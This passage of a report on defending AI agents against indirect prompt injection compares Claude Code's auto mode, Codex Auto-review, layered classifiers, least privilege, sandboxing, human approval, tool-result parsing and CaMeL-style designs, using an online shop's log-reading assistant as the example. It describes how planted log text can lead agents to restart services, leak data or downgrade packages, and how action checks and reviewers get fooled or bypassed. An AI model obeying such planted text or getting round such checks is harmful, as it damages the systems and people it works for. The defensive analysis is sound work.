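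For the second evaluation, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test indirect prompt injection against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, all in auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each against every model, with attacks aimed at stealing data, committing fraud or obtaining passwords. None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. The true success rate for each model could still be as high as about 0.4%, or about 4% if the ten runs of a scenario nearly always have the same outcome.

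The result is weak evidence that auto mode works, because attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average with no safeguards. If that average covers the same three models, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts, and a drop from two to zero could easily be chance. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Attacks tuned on the newer models would probably have succeeded more often, which would have made for a better test of auto mode.

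Later in August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Johann Rehberger, an outside security researcher, had got past auto mode in small trials.

Anthropic says auto mode lowers the risk for most users but "does not eliminate risk", and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Such changes are a large part of what companies would like an administration assistant to do alone.

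### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar check that differs in two ways. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex works inside a sandbox and asks for approval only to go beyond it, for instance to use the network or change a file elsewhere. In Auto-review mode, a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. Anything the sandbox already permits runs without review, so a company that opened the sandbox to its production servers would also exempt many commands on those servers from the check.

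The second difference is that the reviewer reads tool output. It receives the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results. It can also run its own read-only checks, so it can find out who owns a job before approving its cancellation. It may also read the planted text that misled the first agent.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions. These figures measure convenience more than accuracy, because they don't include how many of the 713 approved actions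 were dangerous.

Trębacz and colleagues used artificial cases to measure the reviewer's accuracy. It denied 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of injected actions that would run an attacker's code, reveal secrets or upload data. When they added destructive deletions and data tampering, the share of injected actions it denied fell to 90.2%. They explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because it judged the harm too small, and that researchers often agreed. Administrators might disagree, since a small deletion on a production database can cause a long outage.

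OpenAI's 9.7% miss rate comes from artificial cases and Anthropic's 17% from 52 real ones, so the two figures don't show that Codex's check misses fewer overreaching actions than Claude Code's. The Trajectory Labs evaluation tested both products on the same attacks. Injection succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and no review, and in 42 (5.83%) with Auto-review. These results are better evidence than Claude's that such a check can stop injected actions, because the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol often worked without it. But full access also removes the sandbox, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the figures.

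Codex also gives the agent a reason when it denies an action and tells it not to try to get the same result another way. It stops the current turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the action again and can still refuse. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and they don't expect such systems ever to provide firm guarantees.

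### Requests that leave the limits unstated

An action check can compare a command with the request only as far as the request sets limits. Yang and colleagues tested the checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 development and operations tasks, such as restarting services and cancelling jobs. Each task had a list of the objects the agent was allowed to change. In the live runs, the checks approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that fell outside the list.

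Those rates look terrible partly because, for 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, neither the request nor any earlier tool output contained the rule that the action broke. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets without saying to delete only the user's own. A human approver with the same information would also have had to guess.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request, which stated the permitted environment, owner and component, and submitted the same actions again:

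| Check | Forbidden actions approved: original request | Forbidden actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, whereas changing the threshold did not. Using a stronger model as the judge didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. It appeared to help Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer the second stage, and auto mode treats a refusal as a block.

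Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checks. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. An administrator who writes "restart only the test services that belong to my team" may therefore prevent the mistake before any check has to catch it. The researchers took their limits from the benchmark's answers, but in practice someone has to know the right limits and write them down.

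Some errors remained even when the limits were clear. Codex's reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and, separately, how risky it is. In one run, it rated 30 forbidden actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A company that wants its limits enforced would need a policy in which a lack of authorisation is enough reason to refuse.

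The verdicts also vary from run to run. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 forbidden actions in the first run, and 10 and 16 of the same 24 in two repeat runs. Testing an LLM judge once on each action, as most of these studies do, can easily mislead when the sample is this small.

Yang and colleagues also ran 244 injection cases with each agent, but the agents never proposed a forbidden action in those runs, so the cases could measure only false alarms. The false alarm rate ranged from 0.7% for Codex to 13% for Qwen Code.

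### When two layers multiply protection

Anthropic argues that the protection from its two layers compounds, because an injection has to get past the probe and then get the agent to make a tool call that the judge classifies as both safe and in line with the request. This is harder than getting past one layer, but how much harder depends on how often both layers miss the same attacks.

For attacks that the agent would follow, and with an input screen that removes whatever it flags, the rule is:

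P(both miss) = P(screen misses) × P(check misses, given that the screen missed)

If the misses are independent, the last term is the check's ordinary miss rate. A screen that misses 20% of attacks and a check that misses 10% would then together let through 2%. If every attack that gets past the check also gets past the screen, they would let through 10%, the same as the check alone. A screen that only warns, like Anthropic's probe, lets through more.

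The study of human approval allows a test of whether two layers make errors independently, although its layers are a person and a classifier. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers rejected only six that the classifier had allowed, so both caught 137 commands and neither caught 110. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, in line with their overall catch rate of 13.6%. They caught six. Adding a person would therefore have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%, rather than to the 9.5% expected if the errors were independent. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people too.

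The gap can be much larger when attacks vary in difficulty. In this invented example, some planted texts are openly hostile, while others fit the administrator's task, like a false report of a memory fault:

| Kind of attack | Attacks | Missed by the screen | Missed by the check | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly hostile | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| Fitted to the task | 200 | 180 | 100 | 90 |
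| Total | 1,000 | 220 | 140 | 92 |

Overall, the screen misses 22% of attacks and the check misses 14%. If these misses were independent across all 1,000 attacks, about 3.1%, or 31, would get past both layers, but 92 do. More get through because the second kind of attack is hard for both layers to catch, even though the misses are independent within each row. An attacker who knew this would send only the second kind, and 45% of those attacks would succeed.

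Both layers are likely to have this difficulty with planted evidence about a real fault. The filters that Pasquini and colleagues tested flagged little or none of it, and an action check may accept the suggested repair as part of fixing the fault.

Withholding tool output from the judge removes one reason both layers might miss the same attack, because an argument planted in that output never reaches the judge, even if it fools the screen or the agent. Codex's reviewer lacks that protection, although it can look up facts that Claude Code's judge can't. Using different models for the two layers could also help, since copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Neither measure helps with a harmful command that looks exactly like a sensible repair.

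A team has to run both layers on the same attacks and count those that get past both to find out how much protection the combination gives. The Trajectory Labs evaluation ran Claude's two layers together, but the models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so very few harmful calls could have reached the action check. A more informative test would use recorded runs in which a weaker model followed the planted text. The team could submit the tool output to the screen and the resulting command to the check, without running the command, and then compare the share of attacks missed by both with the product of the two miss rates.

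## What limits the damage when a classifier misses?

When an input screen and an action check both miss an attack, the harm depends on what the assistant's tools and credentials allow. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to those tools. He advises developers to focus on limits that ordinary code enforces, and not just on keeping malicious text away from the model. In the online shop, for example, developers could give the assistant no tool for restarting services, so that text in the error log could not make it restart one.

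### Read-only tools and short-lived credentials

Least privilege means giving an account only the access its task requires. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applies this rule to AI agents, which should get the minimum access for the shortest time. According to CyberMaterial, the NCSC also recommends temporary credentials that an organisation can revoke when the task ends.

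An assistant needs the web server's logs and memory readings to explain the shop's errors, but it doesn't need the customer database. With read-only access to just those two sources, it can't damage the server and can read little worth stealing. It could still mislead the administrator or, like Ask Gordon, leak what it reads.

Short-lived credentials help more against theft than against injected commands. If planted text leads the assistant to reveal a credential that expires in an hour, the thief has at most an hour to use it. But an injected command runs during the task, while the credential is still valid.

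The drawback is that administrators have to predict what access an investigation will need. If a rise in web errors turns out to come from a database fault, someone has to widen the assistant's access during an outage.

David C also passes on a stricter rule from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Taken literally, this would disable a log-reading assistant, because a visitor to the shop isn't allowed to read the log. A workable version would let the assistant keep its reading tools after it has seen outsiders' text, but not the tools that change systems or send data out.

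### Fixed rules for commands

If a company wants the assistant to make repairs, ordinary code can check each tool call against a list of permitted commands. The shop could provide a restart tool that accepts only the names of three services and works at most once an hour for each. Such a rule applies in the same way whatever the model has read. A reliable rule is much harder to write for a general command line, where the same program can do both harmless and destructive things.

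The outsider can still trigger anything the rules allow, including one restart an hour. Pasquini and colleagues provoked a downgrade to a vulnerable version. A rule that lets the assistant install approved packages would also permit that downgrade, unless the rule sets a minimum version.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) found that fixed permission rules reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate on AgentDojo by 8.6 percentage points, even with a simulated person approving actions that needed only human approval to proceed. The drop would probably be larger for an assistant working overnight with no one to approve its actions.

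Somebody also has to write and update the rules. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) admits that after two decades in application security he still hasn't fully figured out AWS's permission system.

### Isolating the machine and its network

Isolation limits what a harmful command can reach once it runs. The assistant works in a sandbox or on a separate machine that holds no passwords, and the network lets it contact only the services on a short list. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC recommended sandboxing in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised.

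These limits would have stopped the downloads in Tenet's attacks, but not the misuse of a permitted connection in the Cloudflare case. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) describes the same weakness in a sandbox that allows e-mail, where planted text can still get an agent to send private data in a plausible message. Likewise, a sandbox around an administration assistant does not protect a server the assistant has permission to change.

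Administrators will notice the restrictions most during an outage. The assistant can't look up a supplier's documentation or fetch a patch unless somebody has already added the site to the list.

### Confirmation by a person

Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, goes further in the list for AI agents it published in December. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the list's principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as a safe, bounded task requires. Two assistants may both have permission to restart a server, but one that has to ask first has less agency.

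A person can stop a harmful command that every other safeguard allows, but the testers in Anthropic's study of human approval let most dangerous commands through. Asking for approval rarely should help, as should showing the exact command next to evidence that outsiders can't write, such as a memory reading taken directly from the server. If approvers see only the assistant's explanation, they may be reading a restatement of the attacker's argument.

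*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent that can ask the user to endorse a text instead of approving every action based on it. If an e-mail contains ten tasks, the user answers one request instead of ten. Endorsement would suit a runbook that the administrator has reviewed. It would be a mistake with an error log, because it would make the agent trust any sentence an outsider had planted there.

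Every confirmation also makes the repair wait for a person, which is a real cost at 3:47 a.m.

### Passing on only the data a task needs

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, start from the observation that tools often return far more than an agent needs. An agent that wants an e-mail address may also receive a free-text comment field, where an attacker can plant instructions. Their method has three steps:

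1. When the agent calls a tool, a language model states what data it expects, in what format, and within what limits. For example, a date has the form YYYY-MM-DD and an age lies between 0 and 120.
2. The model extracts only the data that fits this description from the tool output.
3. The agent receives the extracted data and never sees the rest.

In the shop, the assistant might ask for the time and error code of each failed request. The outsider's sentence is neither, so parsing should leave it out. AIOpsShield does something similar with templates prepared in advance. Parsing doesn't need templates, but it relies on a language model that reads the attacker's text and could be misled by it.

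Some tasks, such as summarising an e-mail, need the whole text. For these, Yu and colleagues add a check that passes the text to a language model and detects whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the application rejects the text or has the model remove the words that caused the attempt.

The table gives their AgentDojo results as percentages. "Completed" is the share of user tasks completed with no attack, and "attacks" is the average success rate of three stock attacks. The researchers' own averages are lower because they include the runs without an attack, where the attack success rate is always zero.

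| Defence | gpt-oss-120b: completed | gpt-oss-120b: attacks | Llama 3.1 70B: completed | Llama 3.1 70B: attacks | Qwen3-32B: completed | Qwen3-32B: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 10.6 | 49.5 | 14.0 | 83.5 | 13.8 |
| ProtectAI (input screen) | 39.2 | 1.6 | 34.0 | 2.9 | 37.1 | 3.5 |
| Tool filter | 65.0 | 2.3 | 44.3 | 3.1 | 72.2 | 3.4 |
| Parsing alone | 54.6 | 2.3 | 38.1 | 2.1 | 63.9 | 1.0 |
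| Parsing, then the check | 48.5 | 0.2 | 28.9 | 0.5 | 45.4 | 0.1 |

Parsing followed by the check stops nearly every attack, but Qwen then completes little more than half as many tasks as it did without a defence. Parsing alone is a better compromise for Qwen, especially if the parser is also given the whole conversation. With that change, Qwen completed 72.2% of tasks and 0.9% of attacks succeeded, but Llama's results got worse.

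The tool filter applies least privilege to a single task. A language model selects the tools that the user's request requires, and the application withholds the others. The filter reduces the number of completed tasks far less than parsing with the check does, and on gpt-oss-120b it did not reduce the number at all. A few attacks still succeed, presumably because they use a tool that the task also needs.

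Yu and colleagues point out that parsing doesn't stop a false value in the correct format. If planted text gives the attacker's e-mail address as a doctor's, the parser will accept it as valid. In a log, the false value could be a version number or the name of a service. The additional check would wrongly treat a runbook as an attack, because a runbook is supposed to trigger tool calls.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

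CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans the work from the text that outsiders can write. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison for an assistant with two language models. Suppose that the shop's administrator asks for the five most frequent errors since midnight and wants them sent to the engineer on call:

1. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the log, has the errors extracted, looks up the engineer in the company's rota and sends the message.
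2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the log in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the log and returns the five errors. It has no tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before it sends the message, it checks a rule that the recipient's address must come from a trusted source. The rota is trusted, so the message goes out.

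The outsider's sentence may distort the list of errors, but it can't cause a restart because the program contains no restart command. If the recipient's address had come from the log, the interpreter could have blocked the message or asked the administrator. Willison's original design lacked this protection, so planted text could have changed the address.

The guarantee is weaker when the program itself includes a risky step. Suppose the administrator says, "Restart the web service if the log shows that it ran out of memory." The program then contains a restart that depends on how the quarantined model reads the log. A forged out-of-memory entry would be enough to trigger the restart. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, call this "branch steering". The shop could avoid it by making the restart depend on the server's own memory reading.

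Foerster and colleagues adapted the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, and a fake cookie notice could still lead it to an attacker's website. A rule can check a command to restart a named service, but a click at certain coordinates could do anything, depending on what is on the screen. This is a good reason to give an administration assistant specific tools instead of control of a web console.

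### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all AgentDojo attacks while maintaining comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found a larger loss of performance on AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates professional tasks to four specialised ones. Across the five models tested, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

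Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. That makes it much harder to find the cause of an outage, where each result determines where to look next. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a completion rate of 0% for CaMeL on AgentDyn, the benchmark with longer tasks, and attributes it to the same inflexibility. The paper's own system, GAAP, can execute in several rounds and completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an undefended agent.

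FIDES, a related design from Microsoft, lets the planner read untrusted text if it needs to. After that, the software treats the planner's decisions as untrusted and requires approval for consequential actions. This suits an administration assistant much better, because the assistant can choose its next step based on what it finds and needs a person's approval only to make changes.

Kolluri and colleagues, who built Prudentia on FIDES, also object to how researchers usually measure the usefulness lost to these designs. Studies have reported losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo, but they compare a protected agent that gets no human help with an undefended one that may do anything. Many products ask a person to approve consequential actions. Compared with an agent that asks for such approval, even a basic version of these designs reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without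 completing fewer tasks. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to each other. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL protected three agents. An orchestrating agent retrieved job applicants' data through a database agent, then told a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. The summary contained text planted in the database. Because the third agent received that text as part of its instructions, it e-mailed the data to an outside address. In Tenet's attack on Sentry, Seer similarly passed a forged remedy to Cursor.

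The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. In tests with 949 attacked cases per model, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the separate channels reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points.

### Detection or design?

Willison argues that detecting 99% of attacks is "a failing grade" in application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Kolluri and colleagues hold that security-critical applications cannot rely entirely on defences that work only with some probability. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) welcomed CaMeL as what seems to be an important advance. Advocates of such designs accept a loss of flexibility. For example, the researchers quoted in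 *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) recommend deliberately building agents that cannot solve arbitrary tasks.

The case for classifiers comes mostly from products. Claude Code and Codex each let one model read untrusted text and plan the next step, and use classifiers to check its actions. An administrator can ask such an agent why a website is slow without knowing in advance what the agent will have to examine. CaMeL's poor results on open-ended tasks are a strong argument for this approach. So is the work of writing CaMeL's policies, because its guarantees hold only if somebody has labelled the data and specified the rules correctly. Peters-Gill and colleagues also acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some of the ways one value depends on another.

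Newer models add to the case for flexibility. The 12.9% average comes almost entirely from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so CaMeL prevented no measured attacks on GPT-5.5 but still reduced the number of tasks the model completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as general immunity, since the later GPT-5.6 Sol was far from immune in the Trajectory Labs evaluation.

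The two sides have different tasks in mind. A nightly report or a routine restart has predictable steps, so a company loses little by fixing them in advance. Diagnosis needs more freedom, but it rarely requires permission to change anything. For administration, it therefore makes sense to let a flexible assistant investigate with read-only tools and to put fixed limits on the few changes it may propose.

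Official guidance also combines the two approaches. digit.fyi reports that the NCSC warns against relying solely on models' built-in safeguards, and suggests adding classifiers, "deterministic provers" and wider technical controls where a failure would be too damaging. David C is more sceptical of filters and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He writes that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

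The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet finalised its advice. In January, its request for information (Federal Register, 2026) listed least privilege, instruction hierarchies and designs with trusted models among the measures organisations already use. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft report, open for comment until 18 December, on attacks on AI agents and ways to mitigate them.

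### An arrangement for a log-reading assistant

The shop could combine these safeguards when the administrator has asked why errors have risen and will allow a restart if necessary.

| Step | What happens | Safeguard | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | The system issues a credential that can read only the web service's logs and metrics and expires in an hour | Least privilege | Nothing yet |
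| 2. Reading the log | Software passes on times and error codes, and replaces requested addresses with numbers. An input screen checks any remaining free text | Data reduction and detection | Reach the model through a field that nobody marked as untrusted |
| 3. Investigation | The assistant works in a sandbox that can contact only the model and the monitoring tools | Isolation | Mislead the diagnosis |
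| 4. Proposed restart | A fixed rule allows three named services, once an hour each. An action check compares the restart with the request | Command rules and detection | Get an allowed restart as far as the approver |
| 5. Approval | The administrator sees the exact command and a memory reading taken directly from the server | Confirmation | Succeed if the administrator overlooks a normal reading |
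| 6. Restart | A separate program restarts the service with its own credential, and records the command and what the assistant had read | Separate credentials and logging | Take the shop offline for a few seconds |

The outsider's original sentence gets no further than step 2, because it is part of a requested address. Suppose instead that a software update adds a new log field, and a forged memory report in that field gets past the input screen. The assistant treats the report as real and proposes a restart, which both the fixed rule and the action check allow. The administrator then sees that memory use is 41% and declines the restart.

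If the administrator approves anyway, the shop loses a few seconds of service. The assistant has no credential for the customer database, and nothing it writes can make the restart program do anything except restart. Its report to the administrator may still be wrong, so the shop displays the report's web addresses as plain text and links each finding to the original log entry.

At night, when nobody is available to approve the restart, the company can postpone it or allow it automatically whenever the server's own memory reading passes a set level. Ordinary monitoring software can apply the automatic rule without input from the assistant.
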